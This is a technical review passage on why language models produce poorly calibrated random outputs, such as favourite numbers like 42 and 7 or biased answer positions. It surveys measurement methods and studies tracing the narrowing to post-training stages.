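# Training language models to produce calibrated random outputs and match target distributions

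## How a language model makes a random choice

A large language model assigns probabilities to text and writes by drawing from those probabilities, one small piece at a time. Most requests have better and worse answers, but some don't, such as a request for a coin flip, a number between 1 and 10, a first name for a character in a story, or the opinion of one person from a population that disagrees. Any single valid reply to such a request is fine, but over a thousand repeats of the request, the model can give replies at the wrong frequencies. Most chat models return a few replies far too often.

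The *target distribution* is the set of probabilities that a model's repeated answers to one prompt should follow. For a fair coin, it is one half heads and one half tails. An *outcome* is the answer itself, such as "heads" or "7", without any surrounding words. An *independent draw* is one outcome from a separate call to the model, with no earlier answers in the prompt. *Distributional calibration* means that the frequencies of outcomes over many independent draws match the target distribution.

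### From scores to a word

Language models read and write tokens: words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries. Given the text so far, the network computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, its score or *logit*. Logits can be of any size and either sign, so a function called the softmax converts them into probabilities. It exponentiates each score $z_v$ and divides by the total:

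$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Suppose only two tokens matter, "heads" with a score of 2 and "tails" with a score of 0. Then "heads" has probability 0.88 and "tails" 0.12.

After the network finishes its computation for this token, a separate and fairly simple program called the decoder chooses the token. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) compares this choice to throwing a dart at a line of length 1. The line is divided into pieces, one per token, each as long as its token's probability. The dart is equally likely to land anywhere on the line, and the decoder picks the token whose piece it hits. In software, the dart is a number between 0 and 1 from an ordinary random number generator. The decoder adds the token to the text, the network computes new scores for the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the decoder draws a token that marks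 the end. Decoders often adjust the probabilities before the draw by removing the least likely tokens or changing the temperature (a number that divides all the logits). Greedy decoding skips the random draw and picks the most likely token.

The model therefore sets the probabilities, and a random number generator outside it makes the draw. If the model gives "heads" a probability of 88 percent, a fair draw returns heads 88 percent of the time, and a better random number generator would not change that. To locate the error, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, computed a small chat model's exact outcome probabilities for 27 target distributions with at most 12 outcomes each. They found the error already present in those probabilities, before any draw. This also makes varied replies poor evidence of calibration. As Gu, De and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion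 of Stochasticity in LLMs*, replies can differ from call to call without following the distribution the user asked for.

### One outcome, many token sequences

A user cares about outcomes, whereas the network supplies probabilities for tokens. The link between them is a sum. If $P(y)$ is the probability of a whole response $y$, then the probability of an outcome $x$ is

$$\pi(x) = \sum_{y \text{ states } x} P(y)$$

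so that "7", "Seven." and "Sure, your number is 7" all add to the probability of the outcome 7. Some responses state no valid outcome (a refusal, or an 11 where the range stopped at 10), and an evaluator who drops them should report how many there were.

Even a bare number can have several spellings. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) directly computed the probability of each integer for 18 families of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). In most tokenisers, "17" with a space before it and "17" without one are different tokens with very different probabilities, so Ansari added the two probabilities. Because "1" is also the beginning of "17", the probability of answering 1 is the probability of writing "1" multiplied by the probability that the model then stops. The sum leaves out unusual spellings, such as "1" followed by "7" when "17" exists as a single token,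 so it is a lower bound, but it has no sampling noise.

Suppose a model must choose uniformly from 1 to 100, and its tokeniser writes one digit at a time. Twelve of the numbers begin with 1 (1 itself, 10 to 19, and 100), and eleven begin with each digit from 2 to 9. The first token must therefore be "1" with probability 0.12 and each digit from 2 to 9 with probability 0.11. After a "1", the model must stop with probability 1/12, write "0" with probability 2/12, and write each remaining digit with probability 1/12. After "10", it must stop half the time. These choices form a tree, and giving the branches equal probability at every step would not produce a uniform choice. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) uses a tree of this sort to turn a distribution over answers into the correct probabilities for every next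 token.

A model may make its random choice before or after the first token of its answer. The actions "move left" and "move right" share their first token, so the model chooses between them at the second. Models that write out reasoning before they answer can settle on a number partway through that reasoning. By the time such a model reaches its final answer, the probability of one token may be close to 1, which is little help in learning how the model chose the number. For these models, Gu and colleagues mainly counted finished answers.

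### Where the probabilities come from

Developers set the probabilities in stages. The first stage produces a *base model*, which has learned only to predict text. Developers train the network on a very large corpus, adjusting its parameters to raise the probability of each token that actually came next. A base model continues a text rather than answering it. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a large Llama base model received the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about governors and executive orders and with fragments of web pages.

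*Post-training* is the later training that turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the developer collects example responses and raises their probability, using the same next-token objective as before. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their judgements, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. A KL penalty usually discourages the language model from moving far from a frozen copy of itself, the *reference model*. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

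*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method often used to train reasoning models. It samples a group of responses to one prompt, scores them, and subtracts the group's mean score from each score. Training then makes responses that scored above the mean more probable and those below it less probable. The scores can come from a reward model or from a program that checks, for example, the answer to an arithmetic problem.

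These objectives treat frequencies differently. The next-token loss used in base training and SFT is lowest, on average, when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. For example, if 70 of 100 identical contexts continue with "heads", the best probability for "heads" is 0.7, even if the data is meant to represent a fair coin. An ordinary reward is computed for one response at a time, so "heads" gets the same score whether the previous 99 flips were balanced or all heads.

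### Two meanings of calibration

"Calibration" more often refers to *confidence calibration*, the match between a model's stated or implied confidence and how often it is correct. For example, about 80 percent of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 80 percent confidence are correct. Distributional calibration is the match between the frequencies of a model's answers and a target distribution. It can be measured for a coin flip, which has no correct answer to be confident about. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, but they call a failure to match a stated distribution "probabilistic" miscalibration and use "distributional" for a failure to cover the range of valid answers.

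Expressing uncertainty and making a random choice can call for opposite behaviour. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) gives the example of an assistant that is 90 percent sure the answer to a question is "yes". It does better to reply "probably" every time than to reply "yes" 90 percent of the time and "no" the other 10 percent. But if the assistant is simulating a coin that should land heads 90 percent of the time, "probably heads" is useless, and it should reply "heads" 90 percent of the time and "tails" the other 10 percent.

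The history of the first kind is better known. In 2023 the launch page for OpenAI's *GPT-4* reported that the base model's confidence generally matched its accuracy and that post-training, which included RLHF, reduced this match. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found a similar pattern within one lineage of smaller models, where the base and SFT versions were better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO. Neither result is direct evidence about coin flips. A model can get worse at judging what it knows and still spread its random answers well, or the reverse, so claims about random draws need their own measurements.

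### Measuring the error, and the error of a perfect sampler

Three quantities recur in those measurements. *Entropy* measures how spread out a single distribution is:

$$H(P) = -\sum_x P(x)\log P(x)$$

With natural logarithms, a fair coin has entropy 0.69, a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time has 0.33, and a coin that always lands heads has 0. Entropy does not depend on the target, so it cannot show that a model has confused a 70/30 coin with a 30/70 coin, since both have the same entropy.

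*KL divergence* compares two distributions:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$ is zero only when $P$ and $Q$ are identical, and it depends on their order. It is 0.51 when $P$ is the fair coin and $Q$ is the 90/10 coin, and 0.37 when they are swapped. It is infinite if $Q$ assigns zero probability to an outcome that can occur under $P$.

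*Total variation (TV) distance* is easier to read. It is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

Total variation distance is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into another. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. A coin with 90/10 odds is 0.4 from a fair coin. A model that always answers 7 when asked for a number from 1 to 10 is 0.9 from uniform, the largest possible distance from a uniform distribution over ten outcomes.

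TV calculated from a finite number of answers is usually above zero, even when the source is perfectly random. A fair coin flipped 100 times lands on exactly 50 heads only about 8 percent of the time. On average the share of heads differs from one half by 0.04, and for a coin that difference is the TV distance. The expected distance shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so 10,000 flips bring it to about 0.004. It also grows with the number of outcomes. For 100 perfect draws, it is about 0.12 when choosing from the numbers 1 to 10 and about 0.37 when choosing from 1 to 100, because roughly 37 of the 100 numbers will not have come up. Ansari ran two conventional software generators through the same analysis as the language models, and after 200,000 draws each they still showed distances of 0.004 and 0.009.

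A measured TV is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what a perfect sampler would score with the same target and number of draws. Arabi and colleagues subtract that score and report the remainder as *excess TV*, so that a perfect sampler scores zero on average. The correction makes different targets easier to compare, but it does not recover the true distance. For example, a 60/40 coin has a true TV of 0.10 from a fair coin. Over 100 flips, its measured TV also averages about 0.10, and subtracting the fair coin's average of about 0.04 leaves an excess TV of about 0.06. With small samples, excess TV can thus make a moderate bias look milder than it is. Ansari avoids this problem by computing the probabilities exactly, but that works only for models that expose their token probabilities and for outcomes short enough to enumerate.

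### When a random number generator will do

Several uses of language models depend on getting the frequencies right. Researchers use them to simulate survey respondents, and the simulation misrepresents the public if every respondent gives the majority answer. Developers use them to generate synthetic data for training or testing other systems, and any skew in the model's outputs carries over into the data. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) adds two more examples, exam questions whose correct option should fall equally often on A, B, C and D, and image prompts that must meet demographic quotas.

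The need is greater in games, because an opponent can exploit a bias. Gu and colleagues consider a guard who can inspect one of four servers at a time and an attacker who has watched the guard's habits. The attacker picks the server with the smallest inspection probability, $\min_i p_i$, and succeeds with probability $1-\min_i p_i$. Inspecting all four equally often limits the attacker's chance of success to 75 percent, and any other policy raises it. A guard who almost never inspects one server makes the attacker almost certain to succeed, and the Gemini models that Gu and colleagues tested came close to doing so.

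When someone can list the outcomes and their weights, the obvious remedy is to let an ordinary random number generator choose. It is accurate and takes little compute, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that applications needing statistical guarantees require external tools. The language model can convert the generator's number into an outcome itself. Given the number 0.639 and a list of seven colours, one model in Gu and colleagues' experiments multiplied by seven, rounded down, and read off the fifth colour, purple. Larger models do this arithmetic reliably for simple distributions.

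The practical objections to using code concern how it is run. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run Python code, the code usually set no random seed (the starting value of the generator), but the results were the same from call to call, probably because the environment fixed the seed. Telling the model to seed from the clock fixed this in a stronger model, but less reliably in a weaker one. Gu and colleagues suggest a sampler that keeps its state between calls. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) objects on principle that a model which needs an outside script for a basic draw has only "memorized the vocabulary of probability". That may be true, but it matters little to someone who only needs fair draws.

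Requests like "Name a random city" are harder, and Baldelli and colleagues use one to argue for training the model itself. A random number generator requires a list and a weight for each entry, and the user has supplied neither. It is unclear whether a town of 20,000 people counts, or whether Tokyo should come up as often as Tromsø. A programmer with a gazetteer could choose a list and weights for cities, but would then need another list for animals and another for surnames, and no list exists of what a nurse in Brazil might write in a survey's comment box. The model could write the list first and a generator could draw from it, but the entries would still come from the same token probabilities.

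## What models return when asked for a random draw

Researchers began testing chat models as random number generators soon after ChatGPT appeared. In 2023 Hopkins, Renda and Carbin asked language models for uniformly random numbers. According to Zhao and colleagues, the answers were often concentrated on one number instead of spread evenly. Liu (2023) asked GPT-4 for dice rolls, and Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024) asked for coin flips. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4's rolls looked uniform only because they were not independent. Most of these early tests used models that answer without writing out any reasoning. The tests from 2026 include reasoning models, and the largest tests make about a thousand calls for each target distribution.

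### A thousand calls per target

Gu and colleagues made 1,024 independent calls per target to two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, and to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro. One prompt asked for a value from the uniform distribution on the digits 0 to 9. A fair sampler returns each digit about 102 times, and the chi-square test adds up the departures from that figure:

$$\chi^2=\sum_{d=0}^{9}\frac{(n_d-102.4)^2}{102.4}$$

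where $n_d$ is the number of times digit $d$ came up. A perfect sampler scores about 9 on average. The p-value is the probability that a perfect sampler would score at least as badly as the model did, and a value below 0.05 counted as a failure.

Qwen3-32B did best of the four models, with a p-value of about $10^{-235}$. A p-value depends on the number of calls as well as on the bias, but we can calculate a minimum bias for the 1,024 calls made here. A p-value this small requires a $\chi^2$ of about 1,120, which is possible only if the model returned one digit in more than a fifth of the calls, at least twice its fair share.

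For continuous targets, Gu and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the share of answers below any given point and the share expected below it. All four models failed on the uniform distribution from 0 to 1 and on the Gaussian (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The mildest failure was Gemini 3.0 Pro's on the Gaussian, with a p-value of about $10^{-42}$, which corresponds to a gap of roughly 0.2. Qwen3-14B's answers clustered about half a standard deviation either side of the mean instead of at the mean.

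The models' written reasoning usually described the target distribution correctly. In one example, the summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning gave each digit a probability of 1/10, then described running an imaginary random number generator. The imagined output was first 7 and later 3, but the model's final answer was 8.

### One long list or a thousand separate answers

Zhao and colleagues tested eleven models on fifteen distributions. The models were GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Small 3.2, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout. The distributions ranged from a uniform number, a Gaussian and a 70/30 coin to heavy-tailed distributions such as the Cauchy, where extreme values are common. Each model produced 1,000 numbers in a single response and another 1,000 through separate calls. A model passed if the p-value was above 0.01.

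When models gave all the numbers in one response, GPT-4o passed six of the fifteen distributions, and the median model passed one. When the numbers came from separate calls, ten of the eleven models passed none. The exception was Llama 4 Scout, which passed the 70/30 coin.

Within one response, each new number can depend on the numbers already written, so a model that has written too many high values can follow them with low ones. It cannot make this correction across separate calls. The better result for long lists is therefore weak evidence that a model can make a random choice, and a list with the right frequencies can still follow a predictable pattern. This may also explain why an earlier study, *Do LLMs Play Dice?* (2024) by Jia Gu and three colleagues, looked more encouraging. It tested five distributions by asking for 100 numbers in a single response.

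Pass/fail results can exaggerate the problem, because 1,000 draws are enough to reject fairly small errors. For example, a coin that lands 75/25 would usually fail a test for 70/30. But Zhao and colleagues also reported the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the answers would have to move along the number line to match the target. For a uniform number between 0 and 1, always answering 0.5 gives a distance of 0.25. With separate calls, every model scored at least 0.15, whereas the best lists scored about 0.01.

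### When the prompt states the odds

For a coin coded as 0 and 1, the Wasserstein distance is the error in the frequency. Six of Zhao and colleagues' eleven models scored 0.31 or 0.32 on the 70/30 coin, close to the 0.30 that a model would score by always giving the more likely outcome.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, saw exactly this behaviour in GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They made 200 calls for each of several targets:

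| Target probabilities | What GPT-4o returned |
|---|---|
| A 70%, B 30% | A every time |
| Three options at 50%, 30% and 20% | The first option in 98% of calls |
| Five options at 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% | The first option every time |
| 1 and 5 at 50% each, never 2, 3 or 4 | 1 every time |
| 1 to 5, equally likely | One number in 94% of calls |

The model's answers depended on the instruction. When Jang and colleagues swapped the odds so that B had 70 percent, all 200 answers changed to B. In the fourth row, the model avoided 2, 3 and 4 as instructed but did not split its answers evenly between 1 and 5.

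Stating the odds made the choice more lopsided. Without them, the logit of A was 6.5 above the logit of B. With the 70/30 instruction, the gap grew to 14.75, or odds of about 2.5 million to one. The correct gap for a 70/30 choice is 0.85.

Some later models do better on the same tests. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 gave the likelier option in 77 percent of calls on the 70/30 target, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it every time. On the uniform 1-to-5 target, GPT-5.4's most common answer still made up 46 percent of its answers.

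The newest results, from November 2026, look more like those of GPT-4o. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each gave 960 replies to prompts in which one of two letters had a higher target probability. GPT-6 Luna gave the less likely letter six times, and the other two models never gave it. Even if every target had been as uneven as 95/5, a faithful sampler would have given that letter about 48 times. Some of Claude Haiku 5.5's reasoning included a statement that it could not randomise, and some of Gemini 3.8 Flash's included an imagined outcome.

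### Favourite values

Most models return one outcome more often than the others, even when all the outcomes should be equally likely. When asked for a random integer from 1 to 100, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78 percent of Jang and colleagues' 200 calls. It answered 7 in 97 percent when the range was 1 to 10, and heads in 85 percent when asked to flip a coin.

Jang and colleagues repeated the 1-to-100 test on five more models. Three web pages, *Claude Sonnet 5 Behavioral Fingerprint*, *GPT-5.2 Behavioral Fingerprint* and *GPT-5.1 Behavioral Fingerprint*, report smaller tests from July 2026 with 30 answers each.

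| Model | Favourite from 1 to 100 | Share of answers | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 200 | Jang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1 | 57 | 33% | 30 | *GPT-5.1 Behavioral Fingerprint* |
| GPT-5.2 | 57 | 83% | 30 | *GPT-5.2 Behavioral Fingerprint* |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 200 | Jang and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 200 | Jang and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 93% | 30 | *Claude Sonnet 5 Behavioral Fingerprint* |
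| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 200 | Jang and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 200 | Jang and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 200 | Jang and colleagues |

GPT-5.4's most common answer was by far the least dominant of any model's, but its answers were still not uniform. Its 200 answers included 59 different numbers, compared with 15 for GPT-4o and about 87 expected from a uniform sampler.

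Forbidding a model's most common answer does not make its other answers uniform. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o not to pick 42, it never answered 42 in 200 calls, but it answered 37 in 52 percent of them. Its distribution over the remaining 99 numbers had a TV distance of 0.85 from uniform, compared with about 0.27 for a perfect sampler with 200 draws. When they forbade 7 in the 1-to-10 test, 71 percent of the answers were 3.

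Gu and colleagues suggest that models often return 7 and 42 because these numbers appear so often in training text. Hu and colleagues point out that people also pick 7 too often when asked for a random number, so the text may reflect a human habit. Word frequency can't fully explain the bias, since base models trained on similar text spread their probabilities more evenly.

Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, used the prompt "Give me a number between 1 and 30", which doesn't ask for a random draw, so favouring one number is not an error. Among the valid numbers, Qwen3-4B gave 17 a probability of 0.79, while Qwen3-8B split almost all the probability between 15 (0.53) and 17 (0.47). These preferences can be easy to change. With a range of 1 to 40, setting a single internal unit of Qwen3-4B to zero raised the share of 17s from 2 percent to 77 percent.

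The language of the request also affects the results. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for a coin flip 50 times in each of four languages, with no written reasoning. GPT-5.1 returned 84 percent heads in English and a split of 54 to 46 in Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always returned tails in English, Chinese and Spanish, but mostly heads in French. A fair coin flipped 50 times lands between 36 and 64 percent heads about 95 percent of the time, so GPT-5.1's Chinese result is consistent with a fair coin, but its English result isn't.

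The same models did better when asked for a four-digit PIN, and Zheng and colleagues describe most of them as nearly uniform. But fifty calls are too few to show that all 10,000 PINs are equally likely. They show only that a model rarely repeated itself, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still did.

### Position in the list

Some biases depend on an option's position in the prompt rather than its value. Gu and colleagues asked models to choose uniformly from left, right, up, down and fire, in that order, and the models returned "up" too often. When the order was changed to up, down, left, right, fire, the models returned "left" and "right" too often instead. "Up" was third in the first list, and "left" and "right" were third and fourth in the second, so the models seem to have favoured the middle of the list rather than particular words.

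Position bias also appears when models write exam questions. Gu and colleagues asked Gemini models to write a multiple-choice question with options A to D and to give the correct answer. The correct answer was usually C. The prompt didn't ask for a random position, so the result shows the models' default behavior rather than a failure to follow an instruction.

Zhao and colleagues asked six models for medical questions with the correct answers spread evenly over the four positions, making 1,000 separate calls to each model. All six failed a chi-square test. GPT-OSS-120B put the correct answer at C in 54.6 percent of questions and at A in 4.5 percent, while GPT-4o put it at B in 46.8 percent and at D in 5.5 percent.

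Changing the labels doesn't remove the bias. When Zheng and colleagues replaced A to D with geometric shapes, Greek letters and random tags, the models favoured some of the new labels over others, often more strongly than before.

The effect of an option's position can also be mistaken for the effect of another feature. In another test, Zheng and colleagues showed models a row of four roses, identical except for a barely perceptible blur on one, and asked for a random choice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the blurred rose in 44 of 50 calls in English and in all 50 in Chinese. They attribute this to the blur, but the blurred rose was also third in the row. Moving the blur to another rose would separate the two explanations.

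### Answers outside the allowed set

When Zhao and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B for draws from a symmetrical Beta distribution in separate calls, some of its answers must have been invalid. The distribution's values all lie between 0 and 1, and no set of answers in that range can have a Wasserstein distance from it of more than 0.5. Qwen3-32B's answers had a distance of 1.5.

Such answers can distort the other measurements in either direction. A few very large numbers can dominate a Wasserstein distance even if most answers are reasonable. But if an evaluator discards invalid replies, as Jang and colleagues did, the remaining frequencies describe only the calls that produced a usable answer. Models also often returned the wrong number of values when Gu and colleagues asked for 1,024 in one response.

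### What the bias does in use

Zhao and colleagues asked six models to write prompts for an image generator, each describing a person in a coat. The instructions gave target distributions for gender, ethnicity, height and coat colour, and each model wrote 1,000 prompts in separate calls. Llama 4 Scout described women in 97 percent of its prompts, against a target of 50.5 percent. GPT-4o never described a Hispanic person, although the target was 20 percent. Llama 3.3 70B described green coats in 96 percent of its prompts, although the target was an equal share for each of seven colours.

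The heights the models generated had roughly the right average but varied far too little. Their standard deviations ranged from 0.9 to 5.6 cm, compared with a target of 10 cm. Asking for one attribute at a time barely helped. Of 20 such tests across five models, the only pass was DeepSeek-V3.2 on gender.

In a contest, the loss from a bias can be calculated exactly. In Gu and colleagues' server-patrol task, the model guards four servers, and the attacker targets the one the model inspects least. The four inspection probabilities add up to 1, so at least one must be one quarter or lower, and the attacker succeeds at least 75 percent of the time. An even patrol holds the attacker to that minimum. If the guard shifts one percentage point of attention from server D to server A, an attack on D succeeds 76 percent of the time.

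Gu and colleagues prompted the models to select each server with equal probability and made 1,024 independent calls to each model. From the inspection frequencies, they calculated how often an attacker would succeed by targeting the least-inspected server. The attacker would succeed about 77 percent of the time against a perfect sampler, slightly above 75, because one server always comes up a little less often by chance. The success rate was 96.6 percent against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9 percent against both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Out of 1,024 attacks on the least-inspected server, Gemini 3 Flash would stop about 35 and the other two models about one, compared with about 256 on any server under an even patrol.

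## Which training stages narrow the output

Base models choose more evenly than the assistants built from them, so some part of post-training must narrow the output. An early explanation was RLHF, proposed in *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by the AI safety company Conjecture. The post's original title ended in "due to RLHF".

The post compared two OpenAI models, the base model davinci and the instruction-following model text-davinci-002. The prompt asked for a random integer between 0 and 100 and began the reply with "Ok, the integer is". The base model's probabilities were fairly even, with a slight preference for 42, whereas text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. With other wordings, text-davinci-002's most likely number was usually 97, 33 or 42, typically with a probability between 10 and 70 percent. When the prompt described the number as coming from a fair die, the model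 favoured the highest number.

But OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* announced the mistake. According to a comment below it, OpenAI said it had used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations written by people and on model outputs that human labellers had rated 7 out of 7. SFT therefore seemed to be what had narrowed the model's output. However, another commenter had learned from Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, that the highly rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few from base models. If some of those models had been trained with RLHF, SFT could have copied a narrowness that RLHF produced.

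*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* then tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and found that the preference for 97 was gone. Across four prompts, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy than the other two models. The post argued that this was unsurprising because RLHF usually includes a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point, and ordinary fine-tuning does not.

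Four prompts provide little evidence, and two of them imitated a programming session rather than a question to an assistant. One commenter also objected to measuring entropy one token at a time, because a model can vary its wording and still end every story with a wedding party, as in an earlier RLHF experiment. Another pointed out that both of the later models descended from code-davinci-002, so davinci was the wrong base model to compare them with. The dispute about these models could go no further because the training data was unpublished.

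### Base models and their tuned versions

Open-weight models allow a cleaner comparison because developers often release a base model together with the assistant they made from it. Ansari compared 15 such pairs, none larger than 8 billion parameters, by calculating integer probabilities exactly rather than sampling answers.

A base model may not obey an instruction, so Ansari gave it two worked examples with other ranges, answered 4 and 9, and let it continue the pattern. For the tuned models, Ansari started the reply with "Answer: ", so that the number came next in both cases. Dividing each integer's probability $P(n)$ by the total for all valid integers gives the distribution to compare with uniform:

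$$P(n \mid \text{valid}) = \frac{P(n)}{\sum_{m=1}^{N} P(m)}$$

This division can mislead when valid answers are rare. For example, one Mistral base model had a TV distance of only 0.061 from uniform, but it gave a bare valid number 2.7 percent of the time. Ansari left out models that gave one less than 10 percent of the time. In a check of the method, one small model gave its most common number in 58.7 percent of 5,000 sampled replies, compared with a calculated 57.9 percent.

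All 15 tuned models were further from uniform than their base models. For integers from 1 to 30, where the largest possible TV distance is 0.967, six of the pairs looked like this:

| Model | Base TV | Tuned TV | Base favourite | Tuned favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.196 | 0.946 | 15 | 17 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
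| OLMo-2 7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |

The decoder contributed little. Discarding the least likely tokens before the draw, as many applications do, typically added only 0.035 to the distance.

Tuning also did more than exaggerate the base model's existing preference, since the most likely number stayed the same in only three of the 15 pairs. A lower temperature would normally have kept that number the most likely and raised its probability. The probability of 17 rose in ten pairs and fell in five, and in Qwen3-1.7B it dropped from 18 percent to 0.04 percent. The pattern was different for small ranges such as 1 to 10, where 7 was the most likely number in most base models and most tuned models.

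Although the favourites varied, the tuned models shared some habits:

- **Endpoints.** Base models returned the lowest and highest numbers 30 to 60 percent as often as an average number in between. Tuned models almost never returned them.
- **Round numbers.** For the range 1 to 100, base models gave the multiples of 10 (apart from 100 itself) 92 percent of their fair share. Tuned models gave them almost nothing.
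- **Odd numbers.** From 1 to 100, a typical tuned model gave odd numbers about twice the probability of even ones, even after Ansari removed the endpoints, the multiples of 5 and the model's favourite. The figure for base models was 1.16. In shorter ranges, a third of the tuned results leaned towards even numbers.

People share some of these habits. Ansari compares the models' choices with those of people in a study by the psychologists Kubovy and Psotka, in which 28 percent of 1,770 people asked for a digit chose 7. Kubovy and Psotka suggested that people want an answer that looks spontaneous, so they avoid endpoints, even numbers and the midpoint. The tuned models generally avoided endpoints too, but they avoided even numbers only when choosing from 1 to 100, and they mostly did not avoid midpoints. Kubovy and Psotka's explanation also doesn't cover the models' avoidance of round numbers.

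Post-training data might carry human habits into the models. Ansari did not test this, saying that none of the models' data is public. But Jang and colleagues describe the whole OLMo-2 pipeline as released, so it may be possible to search OLMo-2's data for random-number requests.

Gu and colleagues found the same contrast with a different prompt. They asked for a digit from 0 to 9, switched off written reasoning, and read the probabilities of the first token. OLMo3-7B-Think gave 69 percent to the digit 3 and 15 percent to 7, while its base model gave every digit between 6 and 14 percent. The TV distances from uniform work out to 0.65 for the Think model and 0.11 for the base model. Qwen3-8B put 97 percent of its probability on two digits.

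Base models are not reliably uniform, however. The Qwen3-8B base model was about 0.12 from uniform in Gu and colleagues' test but 0.475 in Ansari's test with numbers from 1 to 30. West and Potts had earlier concluded from sampled answers that base models are better at randomness than aligned models, in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025). According to Ansari, they also reported that aligned models return 7 too often.

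### From one stage to the next

A finished assistant has usually been through several kinds of training, so comparing it with its base model cannot show which kind mattered. Jang and colleagues also tested the intermediate models on five targets: a fair coin, a 70/30 coin, an even choice from 1 to 5, and two uneven distributions over five options. They made 200 calls per target and averaged the five TV distances. With that many calls, a perfect sampler would score about 0.04.

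The first comparison covered three pairs of base and tuned models. The average distance from the target distribution rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, whose post-training included RLHF, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B, whose post-training included DPO. It also rose from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B, although public descriptions of that model mention only SFT. RLHF on the model itself is therefore not necessary for the effect. Tuning did improve some results, as Llama's distance on the 70/30 coin fell from 0.15 to 0.02.

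The Allen Institute for AI released a checkpoint of OLMo-2 7B from the end of each training stage. The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers.

| OLMo-2 stage | Average TV from target | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 | |
| After SFT | 0.321 | +0.085 |
| After DPO | 0.411 | +0.090 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.442 | +0.031 |

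Every stage made the model worse at following the stated odds, and a repeat with a second random seed gave the same order. But each stage started from the previous stage's model, so the small change at the end might mean that reinforcement learning does little harm, or that SFT and DPO had already done most of the damage. Jang and colleagues say that the sequence cannot separate the contributions of the three methods.

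They also checked whether any additional training would have the same effect. Qwen2.5-Coder starts from the same base model as Qwen2.5-7B and continues ordinary text prediction on trillions more tokens, with no focus on instructions. Its average distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203 and far better than the instruction-tuned model's 0.540. So in at least one case, a large amount of further training did not increase the distance. SFT uses the same next-token loss as this continued training, so the loss alone cannot explain why SFT narrows the output, and the training examples are a likely cause.

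There was still a problem with the prompts. Jang and colleagues gave the base models three worked examples and the tuned models none, and the examples might have encouraged variety. Another experiment removed this difference. It treated post-training as a change in the model's parameters:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$$

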